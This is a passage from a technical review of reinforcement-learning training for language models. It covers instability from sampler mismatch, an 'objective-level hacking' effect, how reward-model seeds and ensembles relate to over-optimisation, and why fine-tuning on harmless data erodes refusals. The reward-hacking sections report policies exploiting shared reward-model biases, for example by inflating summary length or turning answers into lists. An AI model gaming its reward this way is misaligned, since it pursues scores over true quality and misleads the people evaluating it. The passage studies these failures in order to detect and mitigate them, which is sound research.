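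Training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ from the start needlessly slows the early steps, while training is still stable. Zhang and colleagues found that response length could signal when to lower the rate. In both models they tested, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps. They prove that the gradient error from mismatch is at most a constant times T², where T is the response length. Tripling the length therefore raises this bound ninefold, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

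The schedule keeps the learning rate at its initial value until about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurred. It then halves the rate, and halves it again after each further period of the same length, until the rate reaches a tenth of its initial value.

| Model | Surge at step | Halving period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 110 | 125 | Stable |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 110 | 204 | Stable, slightly better |
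| Qwen3-4B-Base | 110 | 250 | Later collapse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90 | 160 | Best result |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90 | 204 | AIME 2024 accuracy declined |

The factor of 1.8 comes from two models in the same family. The 4-billion-parameter model collapsed when the first cut came only 46 steps later. A model that already writes long answers may never show a surge, so the rule might never trigger.

Another experiment rules out simple overfitting. A run on a quarter of the data repeated each problem four times as often, yet it collapsed slightly later than the run on the full set.

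### Evidence for the objective

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, ask why the mismatch between the two programs grows. The software doesn't change during a run, so rounding alone gives no obvious reason for the growth. They propose that small, systematic errors in how much each token counts add an unintended goal to the objective.

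For mismatch, the extra goal follows from the importance weights. Let X be a token's contribution to the objective and ρ its ratio π/μ. An average over the sampler's tokens equals an average of X/ρ over the training policy's tokens. Since 1/ρ averages 1, this gives

E_μ[X] = E_π[X] + Cov(X, 1/ρ)

The covariance is the unintended part. Training can increase it by strengthening the link between a token's contribution and its mismatch, without improving the answers. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking. Unlike reward hacking, it can happen even when the rewards are entirely correct.

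The team tested the idea on the same 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that VeXact used. Truncated importance weights, which reduce the bias in the objective without changing the software, slowed the growth of the mismatch but didn't stop it. Tightening the upper clipping limit from 1.28 to 1.24 and then 1.20 made the mismatch grow faster. Clipping affected only about 0.1% to 0.4% of tokens at these limits. The faster growth counts against a simple step-size explanation, which predicts that tighter clipping makes the run safer.

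Dong and colleagues started from GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses, because its mismatch didn't grow abnormally. They then changed the weight of every token with a probability below 10%. Multiplying those weights by 1.2, 2 or 3 made the mismatch grow, faster for larger factors, and performance fell irreversibly. Lowering the weights also made the mismatch grow, but random weights that averaged 1 and didn't depend on the token did not. Bias therefore seems to matter more than noise, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang's emphasis on noisy gradients.

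These experiments show that a distorted objective can make an existing mismatch grow. They don't show that it could ruin a run that had no mismatch, because Dong and colleagues never used matched software. They also say that their theory is incomplete and that the model, data and hardware may each cause other failures.

Another possible failure of the objective would leave the two programs in perfect agreement. An agent's reasoning can stop depending on its input, so that it writes the same few all-purpose plans whatever the task. Entropy may not reveal this. If X is the prompt and Z the reasoning, then

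H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The total variety in the reasoning, H(Z), is the sum of the variety that depends on the prompt, I(X; Z), and the variety that remains when the prompt is fixed. An agent that picks one of four stock plans uniformly at random has 2 bits of entropy on every prompt, but its I(X; Z) is zero. The objective could encourage this behaviour if all the responses to a prompt earn similar rewards, because the reward then does little to keep the reasoning specific to the prompt, and an entropy bonus favours variety of any kind. Engineers could test whether the reasoning still identifies the prompt that produced it. The mismatch experiments didn't measure this, so their remedies may not help.

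### How the causes fit together

The three explanations conflict less than the papers suggest. Under VeXact, removing the mismatch prevented the collapse, so mismatch was necessary in those runs. In Zhang's experiments, a lower learning rate prevented collapse even though the two programs still rounded differently, so a small initial mismatch wasn't enough to cause it. Both results make sense if mismatch biases the updates and the biased updates move the weights to where the mismatch is larger.

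The remedies would differ in a simple model where the mismatch m is multiplied by 1 + aη − c at every step. Here η is the learning rate, a is the strength of the feedback, and c is the rate at which the mismatch shrinks on its own. The mismatch dies away if η is below c/a and grows from any nonzero starting value if η is above it. Lowering the learning rate reduces the growth factor, a more precise number format only reduces the starting mismatch, and matched software keeps m at zero. A distorted objective would raise a.

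Dong and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop. They report that restarting from an earlier checkpoint or changing the batches didn't prevent collapse, whereas PaLM's engineers got past their loss spikes by doing both. The collapse therefore seems more likely to come from a problem already in the weights and the objective than from unlucky data.

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, tested the remedies under a much larger mismatch by running the sampler in FP8, an 8-bit format that saves computation but rounds more coarsely. On Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GRPO, masked importance weights and learning-rate decay all ended in collapse or sharp decline. The decay may have started at the wrong time, since Zhang's results show how much timing matters, but lowering the learning rate isn't a dependable remedy.

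Liang and colleagues suggest judging each update by its effect on the sampler's policy, because that's the one users will get. They split the sampler's improvement from step k to step k + 1 into three parts:

J(μₖ₊₁) − J(μₖ) = [J(μₖ₊₁) − J(πₖ₊₁)] + [J(πₖ₊₁) − J(πₖ)] + [J(πₖ) − J(μₖ)]

Ordinary training targets only the middle part, the gain in the training software. The paper's method, MIPU, uses truncated importance weights to cover the last two parts together. It then loads the new model weights into the sampler, generates answers to validation problems, and estimates the first part based on whether the training software gives good answers relatively more probability than the sampler does. If the estimate is too unfavourable, MIPU restores the previous model weights and optimiser state.

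Training with MIPU stayed stable on both models. To check whether this was only because MIPU makes fewer updates, the team compared its acceptance test, without the importance weights, with random rejection on the 4-billion-parameter model. Training collapsed even though random rejection discarded 67.0% of updates, while it remained stable with the acceptance test, which discarded 53.5%, so it matters which updates are accepted. The comparison provides less evidence about step size, because every accepted update kept its full length.

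The acceptance test alone prevented collapse but did little to improve learning. Training with it alone gave an average score of 62.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with a best of 64.4% for ordinary GRPO and 66.7% for the full method.

The clearest way to separate the effects of mismatch and step size would be to run ordinary and matched software at both 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ over several seeds, with the runs at 10⁻⁷ lasting ten times as long. If large steps are harmful by themselves, the matched run at 10⁻⁶ should eventually fail too. Adding Dong's distorted token weights to a matched run would show whether a biased objective can do damage without mismatch. None of these experiments would measure how much an out-of-date second-moment estimate in Adam contributes to collapse.

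### Is FP16 enough?

Qi and colleagues say that FP16 virtually eliminates the mismatch. However, when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in FP16, the run collapsed much as it had in BF16. Their learning-rate schedule stabilised the FP16 run with the same halving period as before.

The starting models and data may explain part of the disagreement. Qi's main test used a model that already reasoned at length, on problems it could already sometimes solve. Zhang's test started with a base model whose responses suddenly tripled in length. But Qi and colleagues also had good results with base models of 14 and 30 billion parameters, so the type of model can't fully explain the disagreement.

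Another explanation, based on the simple feedback model, is that FP16 may only delay the collapse. If the mismatch doubles every 50 steps, a run that starts with a mismatch 24 times smaller reaches the same level about 230 steps later. An FP16 run could therefore appear stable if it ended before then. But Zhang and colleagues describe the collapse as similar in both formats, whereas the model predicts a clear delay.

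FP16 is a sensible first thing to try because it takes only a few lines of code and doesn't slow sampling, but Zhang's result shows that it doesn't always work. Qi and colleagues caution that FP16's narrow range may cause overflow in extremely large models. Developers who want faster sampling are also moving towards 8-bit formats, which make the mismatch worse.

### Which runs stayed stable

Results for importance weights conflict even more than those for FP16. In Qi's BF16 runs, truncated token weights only delayed collapse, while masking whole responses prevented it. In Zhang's runs, truncated token weights were the only correction that prevented collapse, and most of the others made collapse worse than no correction did.

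| Experiment | Collapsed or declined sharply | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 1.5B reasoning model | GRPO in BF16, with or without truncated token weights | GRPO in BF16 with whole-response masking; policy gradient in FP16 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | No correction; masked token weights; FP16 | Truncated token weights; length-triggered decay |
| VeXact comparison, Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO | vLLM with recomputation; vLLM with bypass | Matched software; vLLM with truncated token weights and whole-response rejection |
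| Liang and colleagues, Qwen3 with FP8 sampling | GRPO; masked weights; learning-rate decay | MIPU |

The combination in the third row truncates the weights of individual tokens and discards any response whose total mismatch is too large. It followed the matched run closely. Rejection worked better when it was based on the gap between the two programs than on how far the policy had moved since the rollout. The thresholds still need tuning, and without a matched run, engineers can't easily tell whether they have discarded too much.

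Masking whole responses kept Qi's BF16 run from collapsing, but the run learned slowly and reached 95% on the training problems, compared with 99% in FP16. It scored 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% in FP16.

Long runs therefore do not always collapse. The matched GRPO run was still at about 0.93 more than 1,600 steps in, after the recomputation run had fallen to zero. In the 500-step comparison described earlier, both SGD and AdamW finished with good scores. But all of these runs trained on mathematics, and agents that use tools over many turns may fail in other ways.

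### What the warning signs caught and missed

Estimates of KL divergence missed the early decline in the VeXact comparison. Engineers often compute them from the probability ratio r, as either

K1 = −log r or K3 = r − 1 − log r

Under recomputation, both estimates stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps while the reward fell by half, because recomputation compares the training software only with itself. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the training software gives it 0.30 both before and after an update, the ratio r is 1 and both estimates are zero, even though the sampler's and training software's probabilities differ by a factor of 1.5. Positive and negative values of K1 can also cancel across a batch. Under bypass, the ratio includes the sampler's probability, and both estimates rose.

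A more detailed measurement did detect the problem. The VeXact team separated tokens with positive and negative advantages and calculated −(r − 1)A for each group, which shows how the ratio changes the loss. Under recomputation, the shift was larger for tokens in worse-than-average responses. An average over all tokens can hide such a bias, which can still accumulate across updates.

The loss and gradient norm were also unreliable indicators of collapse. Both showed clear anomalies when the REINFORCE runs failed, but in GRPO with recomputation, the gradient norm spiked only after the reward had begun to fall. In GRPO with bypass, the reward fell without a comparable disturbance in the loss.

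Direct measurements of the mismatch gave better warning of collapse. In Qi's experiments, the mismatch grew in every algorithm that later collapsed and stayed bounded in the stable ones. Near the end, some tokens had a probability close to 1 in one program and close to 0 in the other. The mismatch doesn't always give early warning, however. In Zhang's main run, it rose at about the same step as validation accuracy fell, almost 200 steps after response length surged. Length is a less specific signal, because responses can also grow longer when a model is learning to reason well.

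The training reward can also be misleading. In one of Verma's runs, it rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A separate evaluation would reveal the drop if it were large enough. Verma found that results from 36 samples changed order when the evaluation grew to 500.

Logging the mismatch itself takes little extra computation, because the sampler already computes the probability of each token it writes and recomputation produces the training software's value for the same token before the update. Recording the gap between them, separately for rare tokens and for positive and negative advantages, would have captured what the KL estimates missed. Bypass normally skips recomputation, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to the cost of training, but engineers could run it on a sample of responses.

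## Differences between reward models trained alike

In most of the experiments on collapse, a program checked the answers, so every run used the same reward function. A learned reward model adds another source of variation, because retraining it with a new seed changes the reward. Two reward models that differ only in seed may both train smoothly and rank held-out pairs equally well, yet a policy trained on one can learn behaviour that the other would penalise.

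Researchers call this underspecification. Many settings of the weights fit the comparisons equally well but give different scores to unfamiliar responses. Suppose every preferred response in the training data is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the rejected one, and the reward is

r = a · accuracy + b · length

Any a and b that add up to 3 give each pair a gap of 3 and a loss of 0.05. The model rewards only accuracy if a = 3 and b = 0, and only length if a = 0 and b = 3. Both models have the same loss on held-out pairs of the same kind. But if a new response is one unit less accurate and two units longer than its rival, the accuracy model scores it 3 points lower and the length model scores it 6 points higher. Real datasets include some short, accurate responses, which narrow the range of models that fit, but a large network can still fit the data in many ways, and the seed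 helps determine which one training produces.

Optimisation makes these differences matter because it favours responses that the reward model overrates. If true quality and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the top-scoring response's lead over a typical response is due to error.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed experiment on reward-model seeds, described in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, with five seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On pairs of Reddit summaries, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

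The models agreed much less about which response was best. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they made the same choice 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they didn't. With 64 summaries, agreement fell to 43% and 26%, still far above the 2% expected by chance.

Some of these disagreements may be over equally good summaries, so the scores are more informative. When a reward model was used to choose the best of 64 summaries, its score for that summary was 2.21 higher than for a random one. The gain was 1.96 when measured by other models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68, about a quarter less than 2.21, when measured by models with different pretraining seeds. Even that smaller gain could include errors that all the models share.

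Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Models with different pretraining seeds again disagreed more than models with the same one. Those seeds also changed which text the models saw in pretraining, so the effect isn't due to random initial weights alone.

### Validation scores and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is reward hacking in which true quality falls as the reward rises. Coste, Anwar and colleagues studied it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labelled response pairs with the gold model, trained much smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the small models. The gold model then gave the true score of the policy's responses.

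Coste and colleagues tested a group of five small reward models, each with 44 million parameters, that were trained on the same data with the same settings. The models differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The tests used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest score, with n as high as 12,500.

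When the labels contained no errors, the reward model with the highest validation loss was not over-optimised, but some with lower losses were. Validation loss didn't predict which of the five models would be over-optimised, though five are too few to establish a general rule. A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that accuracy isn't a sufficient guide either. The most accurate reward model didn't necessarily produce the best policy, and the best choice depended on the starting policy. A reward model must also score the policy's own responses clearly differently, because nearly equal scores give the policy little to learn from. One small model spread its scores the most, and policies trained on it improved the most on those scores. But the model was inaccurate, and the policies' true reward did not rise accordingly.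 The reward models differed in more than their seeds, so the result applies to choosing a model and doesn't show how much seeds matter.

### How ensembles use disagreement

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k:

- The mean of the scores.
- The minimum, which is the lowest score from any model.
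- The variance penalty, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

The minimum and the variance penalty are conservative rules that lower a response's score when the models disagree. The table gives made-up scores from three models for three answers to the same prompt, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
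| Sound answer | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Exploits model 1 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −0.57 |
| Exploits all three | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

The mean ranks the answer that exploits model 1 above the sound one, because one large overestimate outweighs two low scores. The minimum and the variance penalty both reject the exploiting answer, but they can also reject a good answer because one model underrates it.

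Taking the minimum also requires scores that are comparable across models, and drift in Bradley-Terry scores can make them incomparable. If model 3 scored everything 10 points lower, its score would always be the minimum and the other two models would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues added the score-centring penalty described earlier to prevent this.

In Coste's experiments, best-of-n with an ensemble raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for single reward models. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately flipped, the gain was up to about 75%. These percentages depend on the arbitrary zero point of the gold model's scores, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows the win rates, in percent, of responses chosen or trained with an ensemble against those from single reward models, according to the gold model and with a quarter of the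 labels flipped.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

With best-of-n, the mean did nearly as well as the variance penalty for the larger models. The variance penalty made more difference under PPO, which usually moves the policy much further from its starting point. The cautious rules alone didn't fully prevent over-optimisation under PPO, but they did when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

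### Errors that every model shares

In the three-model example, every rule gives the highest score to the answer that exploits all three models. To see why, write model i's score as

rᵢ = r* + s + eᵢ

where r* is the true reward, s is an error that all the models share, and eᵢ is model i's own error. The shared error s raises the mean and the minimum by its full amount and cancels out of the variance. No rule based on disagreement can detect it.

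Adding more models doesn't reduce s either. If s and each eᵢ are independent with variance 1, a single model's error has variance 2. Averaging five models reduces this to 1.2, and no number of models can bring it below 1.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on human preferences shared several errors. In their dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. Reinforcement learning with the ensemble, or with any of three of the five individual reward models, raised the share of lists to about half. In the summarisation data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but training with the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and the length of the longest text they shared with the original post.

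Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far from that boundary, where the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The ensembles still helped in choosing the best of 64 summaries. Summaries chosen with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the supervised policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% when they differed in fine-tuning seed and 90.0% when they differed in pretraining seed. The next table shows the final reward, measured with a larger T5 reward model, after reinforcement learning on dialogue using 220-million-parameter reward models and the mean rule.

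| KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble with different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The values in all three columns fall when the penalty drops from 0.05 to 0.025, so ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. The larger T5 model may also have rated outputs too favourably, because it was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with a separate judge based on PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, showed more reward hacking.

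Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that cautious ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation. But the label errors in their experiments were random, so they didn't consistently favour a feature such as length. Human preferences can consistently favour such a feature, and every reward model trained on them can learn that bias.

### Recent measurements of disagreement

The 2023 experiments used reward models that are small by current standards, but later work has also found substantial disagreement. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings. It compared their scores, on a scale from 1 to 20, on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. The table gives the average variance across the ten models.

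| Prompts | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the gap between the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 5.56 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Much of this variation is harmless because the models differ mostly by an offset that raises or lowers both responses' scores, and GRPO's baseline cancels that offset. If each model's errors on the two responses were unrelated and equally variable, the gap between the two scores would have about twice the variance of a single score, but it has far less. The disagreement that remains without the offset is almost zero for reasoning but substantial for chat and safety. RewardBench responses don't come from a policy trained against these models, so disagreement during such training could be larger.

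*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports variances of 3 to 14 among ten reward models that share a base model but have separately trained output heads. Because the base is shared, these variances don't include differences due to pretraining.

Banerjee and colleagues use these variances to discourage the policy from pursuing uncertain rewards. In a simulated choice among three options, the policy ended up worse than its starting point 39% of the time when they ignored the uncertainty, and 0.15% of the time when they accounted for it. But their model assumes that the errors average to zero around the true reward, which rules out the shared biases that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

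*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five preference models with different seeds and separate sets of prompts, then tested them on 37,614 unseen comparisons. Their combined prediction was right 92.0% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where they agreed most, and 59.4% of the time on the tenth where they agreed least. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but the most disputed tenth contained only about a sixth of all the errors.

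Running several full reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed alternatives that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles that share most of their weights but have separate output layers, ensembles of LoRA adapters, and single models made by averaging the weights of several reward models. It cites evidence that LoRA ensembles resist reward hacking better than ensembles with separate output layers. This fits Eisenstein's finding that more varied ensembles work better, and suggests that sharing weights saves compute but loses some useful disagreement.

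### When repeated runs agree

Policies trained on the same reward model can turn out very similar. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice with different seeds, using the same 8-billion-parameter reward model and a mixture of mathematics and chat prompts. The two policies differed by at most 2.1 points on eight of nine benchmarks and by 4.0 points, or about eight questions, on the ninth, GPQA. Coste and colleagues also saw so little variation between PPO seeds that they used one seed for most of their PPO experiments.

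Changing the reward model had a larger effect on one measure. In runs on chat prompts alone, Yin and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter reward model with two smaller ones from the same family. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 61.2 to 54.0 with one and 53.5 with the other. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, the runs with the smaller reward models scored slightly higher. These models differed in size and base model as well as seed, and each was used in only one run, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of changing the reward-model seed.

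Runs with similar benchmark scores can still behave differently. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs scored between 49.5% and 50.2% on average across six mathematics tests. In *QLPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO had a standard deviation in accuracy of only 0.5 points across three seeds, but the standard deviation of its response length was about 12% of the mean. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree on individual predictions. A later section considers whether this extends to refusals.

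*Why2Speak* (2026) found larger differences between repeated runs. It measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning after training with two reward objectives. With a reward for accuracy, three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant within its own run, so an engineer who trained only one seed could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion. The differences between seeds were larger than the difference between the two objectives.

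*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that each trained model should count as one independent result, however many prompts it is tested on. Its small DPO experiment compared training on prompts where the judges disagreed with training on random prompts. The gains across three seeds were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. A 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.07, so the experiment can't establish whether the method helps.

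None of these recent studies varied the reward-model seed and the policy seed separately. An experiment could do so by training five reward models that differ only in seed, then three policies on each. Judges not trained on the same preference data would score all 15 policies. If scores varied much more between policies trained on different reward models than between policies trained on the same one, developers with enough compute for only one extra run would learn more by retraining the reward model and training a policy on it than by repeating the policy run.

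## Whether unstable optimisation causes safety loss

A chat model can stop refusing some dangerous requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless questions and answers. The training loss doesn't show this, because it measures only how well the model predicts those answers. Some researchers blame badly chosen optimiser settings, which would make the loss of safety a result of unstable training. Others blame the training examples, or a conflict between the new task and the refusals, which depend on the same weights.

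### The case for better settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions with human-written answers. They then gave it 520 harmful requests and counted a response as safe if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize".

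The harmful-response rate was 15.96%, or 83 requests, with settings taken from earlier work. The team then varied the batch size, the learning rate and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before each update. The best combination cut the rate to 4.62%, or 24 requests, and weight averaging cut it to 2.70%, or 14 requests. The table also gives results for Alpaca, a larger instruction dataset, and scores on MT-Bench, which rates answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 10.

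| Method | Dolly, harmful responses | Dolly, MT-Bench | Alpaca, harmful responses | Alpaca, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier settings | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Best settings found | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |

On Dolly, the best settings improved both scores, so the model didn't stay safe merely by learning less. Better settings also lowered the rate for two other models tuned on Dolly, from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3.

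The gains may be overstated, because the best of many settings tends to score well partly by chance. The tuned Llama model improved less on a second set of harmful instructions, where its rate fell from 8.6% to 5.0%, and its rate of toxic continuations rose slightly, from 5.66% to 6.37%. Kim and colleagues also don't report the spread across seeds, which can be large, as the next section shows.

The result for weight averaging is harder to interpret. The published formula is

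θ̃ₜ = 0.25 θ̃ₜ₋₁ + 0.75 θₜ

This average covers only about 1.3 steps, and the original model's share of it drops below one in a million after ten steps. The averaged model should therefore be almost the same as the current one. When the team lowered 0.25 to 0.01, the average was 99% current weights, yet the harmful-response rate was still only 10.19%. If the software instead continued training from the average, each step would be 25% shorter at 0.25 and 1% shorter at 0.01. Neither interpretation seems enough to explain the improvement. Either the code differs from the formula or the rate varies a lot between runs, so the 2.70% result is weak evidence about the effect of averaging.

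### The safety basin

To explain why settings matter, Kim and colleagues use an idea from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. That paper took a finished chat model with weights θ, moved it in a random direction d, and measured its harmful-response rate S at each point:

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

In each layer, the direction d has the same length as the weights, so α = 0.1 moves the weights by 10% of their length. The team tested the model on 80 harmful requests at each point.

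All four open models kept roughly their original level of safety when their weights moved only a small distance. Beyond a certain distance, safety disappeared almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the safe region around the original weights the safety basin. Scores on knowledge tests, however, peaked at the original weights and declined gradually. The unsafe models still wrote fluently, so the sudden drop in safety doesn't just reflect nonsense being counted as unsafe because it contained no refusal phrase.

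Kim and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they added random noise to every weight of Llama-2-7B-Chat. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model had lost its safety, but its MT-Bench score was falling only slowly. If safety drops this sharply at the edge of the basin, a modest increase in the learning rate could cause a large loss of safety that capability tests would miss.

However, whether a model is in the basin depends only on its current weights. A smooth run and a jerky run that end at the same weights produce the same model, so instability can affect safety only if it takes the weights somewhere that a stable run would not. Peng and colleagues tracked fine-tuning runs out of the basin, but those runs trained on harmful examples, so they don't show that training on harmless data moves the weights along the same path.

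The direction in which fine-tuning moves a model's weights affects safety, as well as the distance. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an alignment direction by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its chat version, and compares it with a harmful direction obtained by fine-tuning on harmful examples. The table gives the largest relative move in each direction at which the model stayed safe.

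| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The models tolerated 13 to 67 times more movement in the alignment direction, so total distance from the starting weights can't predict safety on its own.

### The case for the data

Kim and colleagues' own experiments provide some of the best evidence that the data matters. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations as answers. The harmful-response rate was 0.0% after 15,000 examples and 0.19%, or one request, after 50,000. Optimiser settings alone therefore can't explain the 15.96% rate after fine-tuning on Dolly.

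It isn't clear what made ORCA safe. On a measure of similarity to a set of safety examples, ORCA scored 0.013, compared with 0.002 for Dolly and 0.005 for Alpaca. Kim and colleagues consider even ORCA's score too low to explain the result. A language model wrote ORCA's answers, but that isn't enough to explain the result either, because Alpaca's answers were produced the same way. ORCA may contain some refusals, which would train the model to refuse, but Kim and colleagues don't report checking for them.

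Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran a more controlled comparison. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B. They fine-tuned that model on either the original or the self-written answers, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, with five seeds each. On the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench, the models trained on self-written answers complied much less often than those trained on the original answers. With Dolly's questions and self-written answers, safety improved after one epoch but ended slightly below its starting level.

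There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a model π samples answers y from its own probabilities, the average gradient of their log probability is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Training a model on its own answers therefore has no consistent effect at the start, only noise that differs from batch to batch. Repeating a limited set of answers does make the model somewhat more likely to give them, which could explain the small loss of safety in later epochs.

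This counts against gradient noise as the main cause, because the runs on self-written answers still had noisy batches and the same optimiser, but most of the harm was gone. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the newness of the content causes the damage. However, they don't report how far the weights moved, and a dataset whose examples don't push the weights in a consistent direction would probably move them less. The paper also describes the starting model as instruction-tuned but links to the plain pretrained version, so the model may have had little safety training to lose.

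### When the task and safety gradients conflict

The conflict view explains how harmless data could push the weights in a harmful direction. Let gₛ be the gradient of the loss on examples of refusal and g the gradient of the loss on the new task. A small step of gradient descent on the task changes the safety loss by about

−η gₛ · g

If the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the safety loss point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and a fine-tuning step raises the safety loss. This doesn't require overshoot or noise, so the damage can build up even in a smooth run.

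Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured these gradients while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, 2026). The cosine between the safety gradient and the gradients for mathematics and code fluctuated around zero but was mostly negative. The safety gradient was also much more concentrated, with its ten strongest directions holding 85% of its squared length, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. This may be partly because refusals tend to resemble one another.

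The team tested whether the conflict causes harm by removing it. At each step, their method computes the safety gradient from one example, a refusal to explain how to bypass safety checks. If that gradient opposes the task gradient, the method removes the part of the task gradient that lies in the safety gradient's strongest directions. Otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. The table shows harmful-response rates after five epochs for two of the three models tested.

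| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Conflicts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% |

Task performance hardly changed. Llama's accuracy on mathematics was 84.7% with the method and 84.9% without it.

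This is good causal evidence for the conflict view, but the method may do more than remove conflict. If it only prevented damage, Mistral's harmful-response rate should have stayed near 23.6%, but it fell to 1.8%. One possible reason is that the method filters out updates that harm safety and keeps every update that happens to help it. Mistral might also have become more reluctant to answer requests in general, which would lower the rate too.

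Kim and colleagues tested a similar method, A-GEM, which adjusts each update so that it doesn't increase the loss on stored safety examples. On Dolly it reduced the harmful-response rate to 0.58%, lower than with either better settings or weight averaging, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.81.

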